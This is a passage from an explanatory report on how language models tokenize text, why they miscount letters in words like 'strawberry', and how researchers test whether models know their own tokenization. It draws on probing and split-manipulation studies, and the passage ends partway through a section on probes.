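# What language models know about their own tokenization

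## How a language model receives text and what it could know about that

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text they receive into tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word, a group of digits or a single character. The model therefore takes in tokens rather than reading letter by letter. It also produces tokens, which the tokenizer turns back into readable text. According to OpenAI's help page *What are tokens and how to count them?*, a token in English averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word.

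Most people who have heard of tokens know of them because models tended to answer "two" when users asked how many r's there are in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction to language models for researchers, treats this mistake as a failure of the recent past and attributes it to tokens, since the model never had the word as a sequence of letters. Models often give the same explanation when a user points out the mistake. Researchers dispute how much of the miscounting tokens explain, but even if this explanation is right, a model could give it without any access to what went wrong, because the explanation is common in its training text. To understand what such access would involve, one needs a fairly exact picture of what the tokenizer does and what information it passes to the model.

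### Building a vocabulary by merging

The designer of a tokenizer has to choose a list of units, called the vocabulary. Whole words work poorly because people keep coining new ones, which would be missing from the list. Single characters cover everything but make every text several times longer, and longer texts take more computation to process. The usual compromise is byte pair encoding, which began in the 1990s as a method of data compression. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to splitting words. The procedure starts from single characters, counts every neighbouring pair in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats.

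Their sample program runs on a text that contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. In the table below, a dot marks the end of a word. At the start, three pairs tie for most frequent, with nine occurrences each. The program takes the one it came to first, e followed by s, which occurs six times in "newest" and three times in "widest".

| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | "newest" becomes | "lower" becomes |
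|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | n e w e s t · | l o w e r · |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | n e w es t · | l o w e r · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | n e w est · | l o w e r · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | n e w est· | l o w e r · |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | n e w est· | lo w e r · |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | n e w est· | low e r · |

The vocabulary now holds the eleven original symbols and five new units. To split a word that was not in the text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so "lowest" becomes "low" and "est·". The procedure forms the ending "est" only because those letters often appear together. It uses no information about grammar or meaning, and with different counts it would have split the words elsewhere.

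The designer has to choose only one setting, the number of merges, and real tokenizers use many merges. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), and Barolo puts typical vocabularies at 50,000 to 200,000. OpenAI's tokenizers also start from bytes, the computer's basic units of storage, so they can handle any script. Sennrich and colleagues put a mark at the end of a word, but these tokenizers attach the space before a word to its front. As a result, " red", " Red" and "Red" are three different tokens, an example from OpenAI's help page.

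### How one tokenizer splits "strawberry"

OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, so anyone can look up the standard split of a string, the division into tokens that a model's tokenizer normally gives it. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024, uses a tokenizer called o200k_base, which divides the word into tokens as follows.

| How the word appears | What GPT-4o receives |
|---|---|
| strawberry, at the very start of a text | three tokens: st, raw, berry |
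| strawberry, after a space | one token, number 101830 |
| "strawberry" in quotation marks, after a space | the opening mark with its space, then st, raw, berry |
| STRAWBERRY, after a space | four tokens |

GPT-4o receives the question "How many R's are in strawberry?" as eight tokens, one of which is the whole word "strawberry" with the space before it. A user would hardly notice the difference if the word were in quotation marks, but the space would then join the opening mark and the word would be split into three tokens.

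Published accounts of how "strawberry" is split into tokens are unreliable. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives GPT-4o's split as str, raw, berry, which no tokenizer could produce, because those pieces spell "strrawberry", with four r's. The blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* gives str, aw, berry, with the numbers 496, 675 and 15717. Those pieces do spell the word, but they come from the older GPT-4 tokenizer, and the blogger got the miscount from GPT-4o. They also apply only when no space precedes the word, and the blogger's question had one. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025), a paper on a modified model design, gives st, raw, berry, which is correct for GPT-4o's tokenizer, o200k_base, but also only without a preceding space. All three sources reasonably point out that the model does not receive the letters, but none gives the split that GPT-4o received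 when somebody typed the usual question.

Other companies' tokenizers divide words differently. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) compares several and finds that "running" is a single token in all of them, but "RUNNING" is one token for Google's Gemma 2, two for Meta's Llama 3 (RUN, NING) and three for Mistral (R, UN, NING). A new version of a model may keep the old tokenizer or come with a new one. OpenAI kept the GPT-4o tokenizer for GPT-5 and probably for GPT-6. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) cites an experiment in which seven models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 gave identical token counts on each of 31 test texts, though OpenAI had not confirmed that they share a tokenizer. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer for Claude with Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The company said that the same text could now take up to 1.35 times as many tokens, and Willison measured 1.46 times on one long prompt.

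### A number in place of letters

The model receives only the token's number. "Hello world" reaches GPT-2 as 15496 and 995. Each number is the index of a row in a large table. The row is the token's embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers adjusted during training. Tokens that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar embeddings, so "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "democracy". But the designers reserve no part of the embedding for spelling, and nothing about 101830, one tokenizer's number for "strawberry", indicates that the word has three r's. Similarly, a person who had learned English entirely by ear could talk about strawberries but couldn't hear that "berry" is spelled with two r's.

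A model cannot directly see which letters make up a token, but it can learn this from its training text. That text contains words that people have spelled out with hyphens or spaces, in which case each letter usually has its own token. It also contains misspellings, program code that takes words apart, and the same words in capitals, which the tokenizer splits into shorter pieces.

There are also less direct clues. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) describes an experiment with a tokenizer that ignores merging and cuts every word into threes, so that "enterprise" becomes ent, erp, ris, e. The researchers trained models with this tokenizer and then looked for letter information using a probe, a small classifier that learns to extract a given fact from a model's internal numbers. For pieces at the beginning of a word, the probe was right 50.1% of the time,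 no better than guessing. For pieces further in, it was right 80.3% of the time, because English spelling limits which letters can follow the previous piece. With an ordinary byte pair encoding tokenizer, accuracy on word-initial pieces rose to 75.3%, which the paper attributes to the merge rules. Presumably this is because once "es" and "t" have merged, the model almost never sees one followed by the other. Without clues from neighbouring pieces or merging, the probe found no letter information. The test used only tokens of up to three characters, so the figures do not carry over to a word like "strawberry".

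### What there is for a model to know

In this report, a model knows something if it can state it reliably and use it when relevant, whether or not machines can know things in a deeper sense. Even by this definition, "knowing about tokenization" covers several different things.

A model may know that language models, itself included, work on tokens. It may know how its own tokenizer divides a particular string. It may also know which of its errors come from that division. People tend to confuse these three kinds of knowledge, perhaps because the first seems to cover the other two.

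A person or a model can know that language models work on tokens without knowing how a particular model splits a word or why it miscounts the letters. The blogger who explained GPT-4o's miscount with GPT-4's tokens knew this but had the wrong split. A model that recites str, aw, berry when someone asks how it received the word may be making the same mistake. Even the correct split would not show why a model miscounted. If GPT-4o could report that " strawberry" is a single token for it, it would still be unclear whether it answered "two" because it had never learned the spelling, because it knew the spelling but did not use it, or because it had picked up the answer somewhere else.

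A model can also know that it makes certain errors without knowing anything about tokens. It might have learned from corrections during training that it tends to miscount letters, and take more care as a result, just as people can know that they get seasick without knowing anything about the inner ear. Anticipating errors is useful, but it does not show that the model knows why they occur.

### Reading and introspection

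The most obvious source of such knowledge is a model's training text, which is likely to include help pages like OpenAI's, introductions like Barolo's and many forum threads about strawberries. A model can learn from these that language models work on tokens, much as it learns from other text that bees navigate by the sun. Developers can also train a model on statements about itself, or place such statements in the instructions that precede a conversation. Most of the public text describes language models in general, or some older model, and may not be true of the model trained on it. Some of it is also wrong, as the strawberry splits show.

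Introspection is a self-report that depends on the model's own internal state and not only on text it has learned about language models. A model could in principle report on its tokenization this way, because a word that arrives as one token brings in one embedding and a word that arrives as three tokens brings in three. But a fluent answer is no evidence of introspection, since the model could give the same answer using only what it has learned from text.

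A byte-level model reads text as bytes, roughly one per English letter, instead of subword tokens. If someone trained such a model on ordinary web text and asked why it had miscounted letters, it might answer that it works on chunks of words and cannot see letters. That explanation would be false for this model, so it would have to come from the training text.

A more practical test is to keep the same model and change how the text is split. Most strings can be split in many valid ways, and an experimenter who controls the model's input can choose a non-standard one. "Strawberry" could be entered once as three pieces and once as ten single letters, and the model asked each time how many tokens the word had. The visible text is identical, so the model can't use anything it has read to distinguish the two cases. If its answers correctly follow the change, they depend on something internal.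 Different answers alone wouldn't show this, because an unfamiliar split might disturb the model's answer without the answer being about the split. If the model says "str, aw, berry" both times, reading is the better explanation. Researchers have begun to apply similar manipulations to other kinds of self-report.

The test requires a record of the actual tokens, because different tokens can produce the same transcript. *Say Anything but This* (2026) documents cases in which a model outputs a word without its leading space where the version with the space belongs, or outputs the space as a separate token. After software cleans up the spacing, the reader sees the same text.

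Claude allows a weaker test that needs no control over the input. Anthropic has not released the tokenizer of its current models, so *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) relied on a reverse-engineered version of Claude's splitting rules. The tokenizer changed with Opus 4.7, so earlier findings about particular words may also be out of date. A newer Claude model could therefore have learned little about its own splits from correct text, and it would be interesting, but not conclusive, if it reported them accurately. Common words tend to be single tokens in any large vocabulary, and a model that has read this can guess well. The proper comparison is with a different model, trained on similar text, that guesses Claude's tokens. Introspection becomes a serious possible explanation only if Claude is more accurate than that model.

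### When a self-explanation is correct

A self-explanation is the cause a model gives for its own answer or error. It is correct only if that cause operated in that case, so a statement can be true of language models in general and still be wrong as a self-explanation. The blogger found that ChatGPT counted correctly when the word arrived as "s t r a w b e r r y", with each letter separate. Suppose it had miscounted even then, and had attributed the error to processing text as tokens instead of letters. Language models do process text that way, but the explanation would be wrong because every letter had its own token, so tokenization did not hide the spelling.

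The natural way to check whether the split caused an error is to ask whether the error would have disappeared if only the split had been different. If so, the split was one of its causes. Errors commonly have several causes, so a model that names one of them is correct, even if its explanation is incomplete.

A correct explanation can still be a confabulation, which is a plausible explanation produced without access to the real cause. If most miscounts did come from tokens, a model that attributed every miscount to tokens would usually be right. A fair assessment therefore has to include errors that tokens did not cause and check whether the model's explanation changes.

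*State Stream Transformer (SST)* reports that an unmodified model, told to show its work, wrote out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y correctly, remarked that it saw one R, and then gave the answer as two. The paper suggests that the error probably stems from an interaction between tokenization and imperfect reasoning habits. That may be so, if the model fell back on a ready answer for the word as a unit. But the model had already written out the letters in the right order, so an explanation such as "I cannot see individual letters" would have described a problem it had already overcome.

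*Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) reports the other case. OpenAI's o1 had to count the a's in a string of between 30 and 40 a's and b's. It listed the letters one at a time, numbered each a, and reached 27 when the correct answer was 26. The numbering has no gaps or repeats, so the error must be in the list, which did not match the string. Tokenization could cause an error when a model turns tokens into separate letters, so if o1 had blamed tokenization, the explanation would have been plausible. But o1 might equally have lost its place in a long run of identical letters, as people also do, and the transcript alone is not enough to tell which happened.

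## Experiments that change how words are split

A single transcript seldom shows why a model miscounted. To find the cause, experimenters can ask many similar questions, change how the words are split, and check whether the errors go away. Three groups published studies of letter counting in late 2024, soon after the strawberry question became famous. Two concluded that tokenization is not the main problem, but the third found that tokenization could lower a model's accuracy from 90% to 9%.

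The models in those studies are now old, but the disagreement matters for judging how models explain their own errors. If tokenization does not cause most letter errors, models that attribute those errors to it are repeating a popular mistake from their training text.

### Ordinary words and random strings

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, asked nine models four kinds of question about 500 randomly chosen English words: how often a given letter occurs in the word, whether the word contains a given string, how many letters it has, and how many different letters it has. GPT-4o scored 82.4% on counting a given letter and between 87% and 92% on the other tasks. The other eight were small models that anyone can download, and most did far worse. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 34.6% on counting a given letter.

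The letter to be counted appeared at least once in every word and 1.22 times on average, so the right answer must have been "one" for more than three quarters of the words. A program that always answered "one" would have come close to GPT-4o's score or beaten it, and would have beaten Llama 3 by more than 40 points. The small models therefore often counted letters that weren't there, as well as losing track of repeated ones. Llama 3, for example, counted two a's in "confusable".

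Xu and Ma tested whether tokens were to blame by altering the text to make the tokenizer favour shorter pieces, for example by putting dashes, spaces or commas between the letters or by shuffling them. They also bypassed the tokenizer and fed in the word as single-character tokens, leaving the rest of the question as usual. No alteration of the text helped every model, and the single-character tokens gave scores similar to or worse than those with the standard split. Xu and Ma concluded that the tokenization explanation is simply wrong. That conclusion is stronger than the altered-text results support, since an alteration can help some models without helping all of them. The single-character test is better evidence because it left the visible text unchanged.

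Having models write out intermediate steps before answering did help, bringing GPT-4o close to 100% on all four tasks. When Llama 3 reasoned first, it spelled out c-o-n-f-u-s-a-b-l-e and found one a. The word had the same tokens as before, so the model could already spell it but had not used the spelling. Its earlier answer was therefore not due to a lack of access to the letters, although the split might still have made them harder to use.

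GPT-4o's accuracy on letter counts rose from 82.4% to 93.4% when Xu and Ma asked how often the letter "shows up" in the word instead of how many there are. The new wording removed more than half of the errors without changing the word's tokens, since they put the word in quotation marks both times. They did not emphasize this result, because no wording helped consistently across models and tasks. Perhaps some wordings led GPT-4o to spell out the word more often before answering, which it was free to do.

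Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, came to the opposite conclusion. Instead of words, they used random strings made up of two letters, such as a's and b's. The models ran on the companies' own servers, so the researchers could not choose the tokens directly and changed the split by adding separators. An unbroken string is split into tokens of two to four letters. Adding a space or comma between letters puts each letter in a separate token, often together with the separator. Adding quotation marks around each letter as well gives it a token to itself.

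The table shows how accurately GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, counted the a's in strings of a's and b's. Each figure is an average over 1,000 strings. In the "written out" columns, the prompt included an instruction to keep a running count in the answer.

| Format of the string | 10–20 letters, direct answer | 10–20 letters, written out | 30–40 letters, direct answer | 30–40 letters, written out |
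|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Spaces | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Commas and spaces | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| Each letter in quotation marks | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

For strings of 10 to 20 letters, written-out counting raised accuracy by about 16 points when the string was unbroken and by 46 when every letter had its own token. For the longest strings, it lowered accuracy unless there were separators. Zhang and colleagues explain these results by the usual design of language models, which have a fixed number of layers and so can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence without writing anything down. A running count takes one step per letter, and writing it down and reading it back gives the model as many steps as it needs. But if the model undercounts the a's in a token such as "abaa", every later number is wrong.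 In the unbroken strings the researchers examined for this, all the wrong answers were too low, as one would expect if the model was missing letters inside tokens.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A model has seen most ordinary words many times and has had chances to learn their spelling, so it usually gets the letters right when it writes a word out, however the tokenizer split it. Little in its training text would teach it which letters are in "abaa". Xu and Ma also tested single-character tokens and written-out reasoning separately, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the largest gains when they separated the letters and had the model write out its count.

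To count letters correctly, a model has to identify the letters and add them up. Written-out reasoning can help with both steps when the string is an ordinary word, because the model spells the word as it goes. With a random string it helps only with the adding, so the model depends on how the string is split to identify the letters. This explanation fits both sets of results, though neither study tested it directly. It also fits the results for a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With written-out counting, Claude was right on 86.3% of the shorter unbroken strings, which left little room for separators to improve its accuracy. On strings of 30 to 40 letters, its accuracy rose from 50.6% to 91.4% when Zhang and colleagues added commas.

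If a model miscounts the letters of a long random string and attributes the error to tokenization, that explanation may well be right. It is much less convincing for a common word that the model can spell on request.

### Which words models get wrong

In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024), Fu, Ferrando and colleagues kept the models' usual tokenization and looked at which words led to counting errors. They gave eight models 10,000 words and asked for the count of every letter in each word, without any explanation. The prompt included "strawberry", with its three r's, as a worked example. A word counted as wrong if the count for any letter was wrong. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words, and most of the other models failed on more than half.

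They then calculated how strongly errors correlated with various properties of the words. In the table, 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one, and each range covers the eight models.

| Property of the word | Correlation with errors |
|---|---|
| Number of repeated letters (all letters minus distinct letters) | 0.45 to 0.72 |
| Repeated letters, counting only letters found in several tokens | 0.37 to 0.62 |
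| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Average frequency of its tokens | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Frequency of the word | −0.05 to 0.02 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the difficulty lies in counting, not tokenization, partly because the models seldom reported letters that a word did not contain and so seemed able to find the letters. Also, when a letter occurred exactly twice, error rates were similar whether both occurrences were in the same token or in different ones.

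One of their findings does count against a simple version of the tokenization explanation. If models miscounted because they had never learned to spell a word, they should have done worse on rare words, but they hardly did. The word frequencies came from a large public collection of web text because the developers do not publish their training data, but this is unlikely to have hidden a strong effect.

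The other correlations are harder to interpret. Every word in the study reached the models as tokens, so the study could compare different splits but not tokenized words with untokenized ones. The number of tokens is also a poor measure of how well the letters are hidden. A ten-letter word that arrives as one token gives the model no separate letters, while the same word in five pieces gives it more information about the spelling. But words split into many pieces tend to be long, which makes the task harder. A weak correlation could result from these two effects partly canceling out.

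The strong correlation between errors and repeated letters has a similar problem, because missing spelling information could also produce it. A model that knew which letters a word contains, but not how often each occurs, might answer "one" every time. It would then be wrong about exactly the words with repeated letters, without ever trying to count. Fu and colleagues mention something close to this: models may favour the answers zero and one because most letters occur that often. Most of the errors on letters that occurred two or three times were indeed too low. The same-token comparison does not rule out this explanation either, because the letters are inside tokens in both cases.

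Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, repeated this kind of analysis on a larger scale, with 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters and seven models that had to answer with only a number. They also found that the number of tokens hardly mattered for counting letters. Its correlation with a correct answer averaged −0.05, compared with −0.31 for the true count. The models did much worse when asked for the position of a letter in the word, such as the last n in "cinnamon". GPT-4o got 89.5% of the counts right but only 63.1% of the last positions, and the average over all models fell from 77.3% to 32.4%. For GPT-4o, the best predictor of an error in locating a letter was the length of the token that contained it, ahead of the length of the word and the position of the letter.

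This makes sense if models learn which letters a token contains more easily than they learn the letters' order. It also means there is probably no single answer to whether tokens cause letter errors. When a model attributes an error to its tokens, the explanation has somewhat better support if the error was about a letter's position than if it was about a count. The evidence is still correlational, and the correlations are modest (about −0.25 for GPT-4o). Uzan and Pinter chose this approach because they distrusted separators, which lengthen the input and make it unlike the model's training text.

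### The same text in different tokens

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, changed the tokens without adding separators or otherwise altering the text. They gave three small open models ordinary English questions, split in non-standard ways that would almost never have appeared in training. The models still performed surprisingly well. Across 20 benchmarks, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4% of its usual performance when the split was random and 90.8% when every character was a separate token. Llama 3.1 kept 87.7% and 79.4% respectively.

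They also tested Llama 3.1 on letter counting with 1,001 questions, each about the most frequent letter in a string of 5 to 10 characters that the model would normally receive as a single token. It got 66.5% right with the standard split and 73.5% with single-character tokens. It also became better at making up phrases to fit an acronym. Regrouping digits produced a much larger improvement in its arithmetic.

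The two runs differed only in how the strings were split. Giving Llama every letter separately produced a net reduction of about a fifth in its counting errors, so the standard split caused at least some of them. The other four fifths remained, so if Llama had attributed every error to its tokenization, it would have been wrong in most cases, at least for this model and these strings.

Xu and Ma had found no such gain from single-character tokens, even though their models included Llama 3, a close relative. The questions may explain the difference. Zheng and colleagues used strings whose letters the tokenizer normally hides completely, and asked how many times the most frequent letter occurs. Xu and Ma asked about any letter in any word, and the answer was usually "one".

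However, single-character tokens did not help with every letter task. On CUTE, a benchmark of tasks such as spelling words out and swapping, deleting or replacing letters, Llama 3.1 scored 68.0% with the standard split and 52.7% with single characters. Its score on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with letters, fell by about the same amount, 16 points. The most likely explanation is that text in single characters is harder for the model to process in general, and that this difficulty can outweigh the benefit of having the letters separate. That would also explain why forcing single-character tokens did not help the models that Xu and Ma tested.

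Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a model can tell an unusual split from a misspelling. They showed Llama 3.1 two versions of a word, one spelled correctly but split in a non-standard way, the other misspelled but split in the standard way, and asked which was misspelled. It was right 55.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In a separate test, it correctly repeated words with a non-standard split 92% of the time, so it recognized the words even though it could hardly distinguish an odd split from a spelling mistake. After input with non-standard splits, models that had not yet been through instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests, produced garbled text with words like "Yoou" and "haviin", apparently because they treated the unusual splits as spelling errors and imitated them.

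If a model in an introspection test said that a word looked strange after its split was changed, it would be correctly reporting that something was unusual. That wouldn't show that it knew how the word was divided. Results from a small 2024 model also may not apply to larger, newer ones.

English is also an easy case. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the general part of the experiment in 27 languages. Random non-standard splits lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 by 24% on average, those of Qwen3 by 11% and those of Google's Gemma 3 by 10%. Splitting text into single characters lowered them by 41%, 16% and 21%. Scores fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. None of the six tasks was about letters, so the study does not show whether the counting result holds outside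 English. Because Llama was the most sensitive of the three models, an experiment that forces characters on a Llama model may underestimate how much of the model's ability the standard split hides.

Ghosh and Jyothi reduced the losses by training the models further on varied splits. Much of the loss therefore comes from a lack of training on such splits.

### Models that train on letters

Splitting words into characters at the time of use shows how a model trained on ordinary tokens handles text spelled out letter by letter. It does not show how a model would perform if it had been trained on characters from the start. A token-based model has seen some single-letter tokens in training, but has rarely had to read ordinary sentences made of them. Finding out how tokenization affects letter skills therefore requires experiments that change how words are split during training.

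In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2025) used 19 artificial tasks to study how models with ordinary tokens acquire letter-level skills. The skills appeared suddenly and only late in training. The researchers regard tokenization as the obstacle, because a token carries so little information about its letters. But they found that models pick up this information much as they pick up common-sense knowledge, from many scattered pieces of evidence that eventually connect. They also proposed a small change to the model's design that made it considerably better at letter tasks while keeping the tokens.

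On this account, tokenization delays letter skills but does not prevent them. A model that fails at a letter task early in training succeeds later with the same tokens, once it has had enough training to compensate for them. "I process tokens, not letters" is therefore an incomplete explanation of the early failure, even where it is relevant.

The opposite approach is to remove the tokenizer. In October 2026, researchers at LMU Munich, the Allen Institute for AI and several other institutions published a method in *Nature* for converting an existing model into a byte-level one. According to LMU Munich's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the conversion takes less than 1% of the training that such a model typically needs, and the converted models are much better at tasks like spelling a word backwards. The same researchers gave detailed scores in an earlier report, *Bolmo* (Minixhofer,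 Murray and colleagues, 2025).

Bolmo is a byte-level model built from Olmo 3, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. It adds a small network that reads bytes and collects them into groups, and another that turns the output back into bytes. Between them, the large central part of Olmo 3 processes the groups. In the first stage of training, the central part stayed fixed while the new parts learned to imitate Olmo 3. In the second stage, all the parts trained together. Bolmo scored 78.6% on CUTE, where Olmo 3 had scored 56.9%.

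Most of that difference did not come from the switch to bytes. Minixhofer and colleagues had included letter exercises in the additional training, made with the same software as CUTE but with different words. The exercises made up about 0.04% of the data. As a control, the researchers gave the original Olmo 3 the same additional training without converting it.

| Model | Reads text as | Score on CUTE |
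|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | tokens | 56.9% |
| Olmo 3 with the additional training | tokens | 72.9% |
| Bolmo (converted, with the additional training) | bytes | 78.6% |
| TFree-Hat, an earlier byte-level model | bytes | 54.2% |
| BLT, an earlier byte-level model | bytes | 52.3% |
| EvaByte, an earlier byte-level model | bytes | 50.8% |

The additional training raised the score by 16 points while the model kept its tokens, and the conversion added about 6 more, so training reduced letter errors more than removing the tokenizer did. The three older byte-level models had direct access to every letter but still did slightly worse than Olmo 3 with its tokens. Minixhofer and colleagues suspect this is because Olmo 3 was trained on more text. They also found that their own byte-level models learned letter skills during the short conversion only when the data included the exercises.

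Bolmo still gets about one CUTE question in five wrong. No tokenizer cuts up its text beforehand, so those errors cannot come from one, but Bolmo does still use something like tokens. Minixhofer and colleagues trained it to group bytes much as Olmo's tokenizer would have done, and each byte also receives an embedding from the old token vocabulary. Most of the computation still takes place on chunks of words, so if Bolmo attributed a spelling mistake to chunks, that explanation would be more plausible than it sounds.

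*Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) offers some evidence that this grouping matters. The paper compares models that process text as single bytes throughout with models that group bytes into words for part of the process, using a model with ordinary tokens as a reference. The pure byte model was clearly the best on CUTE, but no model was clearly best on general benchmarks. The decisive factor was whether attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each unit of text to others, worked on characters or words. Designs in which it worked on characters at every layer did much better on letter tasks than designs in which it worked mostly on words. Together with the Olmo control, this suggests that working on chunks makes letter tasks harder, but that a modest amount of suitable practice makes up for much of the difference.

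CUTE tests spelling and editing more than counting, so these scores do not measure how often a byte-level model would miscount the r's in "strawberry". The older argument about the limits of counting without written steps would apply to such a model too.

### Scores on letter tasks now

Even for a single model, accuracy on letter tasks depends heavily on the test. These are the results for GPT-4o on counting letters.

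| Test | Form of the answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One letter in a word (Xu and Ma) | free | 82.4% |
| The same with the best wording | free | 93.4% |
| The same with written-out reasoning | reasoning, then a number | nearly 100% |
| One letter in a string of 4 to 10 characters (Uzan and Pinter) | number only | 89.5% |
| Every letter in a word (Fu and colleagues) | counts only | 83% |

There seem to be no comparable published scores for the leading models of late 2026, with or without reasoning. Benchmark designers have moved on to harder problems, and few people still consider letter counting a useful measure of progress. The most recent evidence on widely used models comes from *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), which notes that the most advanced models now answer the strawberry question correctly when asked directly. But in November 2025, ChatGPT 5 and Claude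 4.5 still made errors on slight variations, such as counting the r's in an invented word or answering questions about misspelled words. One of Google's Gemini models failed when "strawberry" had an extra r and the question included a confusing remark in parentheses. The paper shows selected failures, which it describes as not hard to find, and gives no error rate. The models it tested have since had several successors.

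The paper also presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers have trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. If they have, a correct answer to it is now only weak evidence of how well a model handles letters. Such training could also cause errors. A model that has learned to answer "three" for "strawberry" may give the same answer for a misspelling with four r's, and that mistake would come from the learned answer rather than from tokenization or counting.

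Older results give good reason to expect few errors on ordinary words from models that use reasoning or tools. GPT-4o was almost perfect in 2024 when it reasoned first, and reasoning models now do this by default. Programming models in Xu and Ma's study counted correctly when they wrote a short program to do it, although the same models often failed when they answered in words. The model only has to copy the word into the program, which it can do token by token without knowing the spelling, and the program then receives ordinary text with all its letters. A correct count from a model that can run code is therefore no evidence that the model knows which letters are in the word.

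## Measurements of letter information inside models

Since 2021, researchers looking inside models that receive only token numbers have repeatedly found information about letters. When a model's output attributes a miscount to being unable to see letters, that is accurate about the input, but the model may still have had information about the spelling when it answered. Researchers disagree about how complete this information is and why models so often answer as if it weren't there.

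### Reading letters from embeddings

The usual tool is again the probe. To find out whether embeddings contain information about the letter "a", a researcher takes several thousand tokens, labels each by whether it contains an "a", and trains the probe to predict the label from the embedding. The language model stays unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on tokens that were not in its training data. If it does clearly better than guessing, the embeddings must contain something that correlates with the letter's presence.

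The training and test tokens must not overlap, or the probe could memorize the answers. Keeping them separate is not always enough. A probe trained on "dog" would probably get "dogs" right without any general ability to extract spelling, because the two tokens have similar embeddings and nearly the same letters.

Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, measured how much this matters. They trained a probe to spell out whole tokens from their embeddings alone, using 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary, and tested it on 1,000 others. They then repeated the test with stricter rules about what could appear in training. The table shows how many of the test tokens the probe spelled perfectly. RoBERTa is an English model from the same year as GPT-2, and AraBERT is an Arabic one.

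| Tokens kept out of the probe's training | RoBERTa-Large | GPT-2 Medium | AraBERT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the test tokens | 31.8% | 32.9% | 40.9% |
| Also the 20 most similar tokens to each | 18.2% | 17.9% | 21.9% |
| Also other forms of the same word | 17.7% | 16.5% | 19.5% |
| (Random numbers instead of embeddings) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The stricter rules cut the scores roughly in half, so much of the original success probably came from resemblances between related words. But the probe could still spell one in every five or six unfamiliar tokens.

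Itzhak and Levy also trained a new RoBERTa whose embeddings contained nearly complete spellings from the start. After 1,000 steps of training it was no better at predicting text than an ordinary RoBERTa. Apparently, predicting text requires only some spelling information, and models learn that much during ordinary training.

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained probes to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter. They kept all forms of a word together in either the training set or the test set. Their best probe, on the 2021 open model GPT-J, reached an F1 score of 93.7 out of 100, compared with 48.4 for a probe on random embeddings. F1 accounts for both letters the probe misses and letters it wrongly reports.

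Kaushal and Mahowald's figure of 93.7 seems too high for an average over the alphabet. They put u, a, o and e between 83 and 86, and report only that the easiest letters are above 93. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* concludes that the published figures are for the letter z alone. In that paper, a probe of GPT-J was right 88.0% of the time over all letters, and 84.0% when the tokens with and without the letter were equally long. Longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so without this control a probe could gain an advantage by detecting length alone.

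Even 84% does not mean that the embeddings record letters directly. About 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so a probe can do fairly well on y just by recognizing adverbs. When Kaushal and Mahowald gave a probe only grammatical information, it scored 61, well below GPT-J's embeddings but better than chance. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* trained a small model on text in which each token was replaced by a random string, always the same string for the same token. This kept the text's grammar and meaning but removed any connection between meaning and spelling. The probe's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 53.8%, close to guessing. Much of a small model's apparent knowledge of letters may therefore be knowledge about words that lets a probe guess their letters.

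### Where models find the rest of the spelling

Models spell well, which is surprising if their embeddings contain only part of each token's spelling. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) tested four models with about 7 billion parameters on single tokens of five or more letters. Given a few examples, Llama 3 spelled 94.4% of its tokens perfectly. But a probe on the embeddings of Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 identified the first letter only a little over 80% of the time and did steadily worse on later letters.

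Finding where the other letters come from requires following a token through the model. The token starts as an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer changes the list, partly by using attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. The list at any point is called a hidden state, and a probe can read it just as it reads an embedding. The final hidden state of the prompt's last token determines which token the model writes next.

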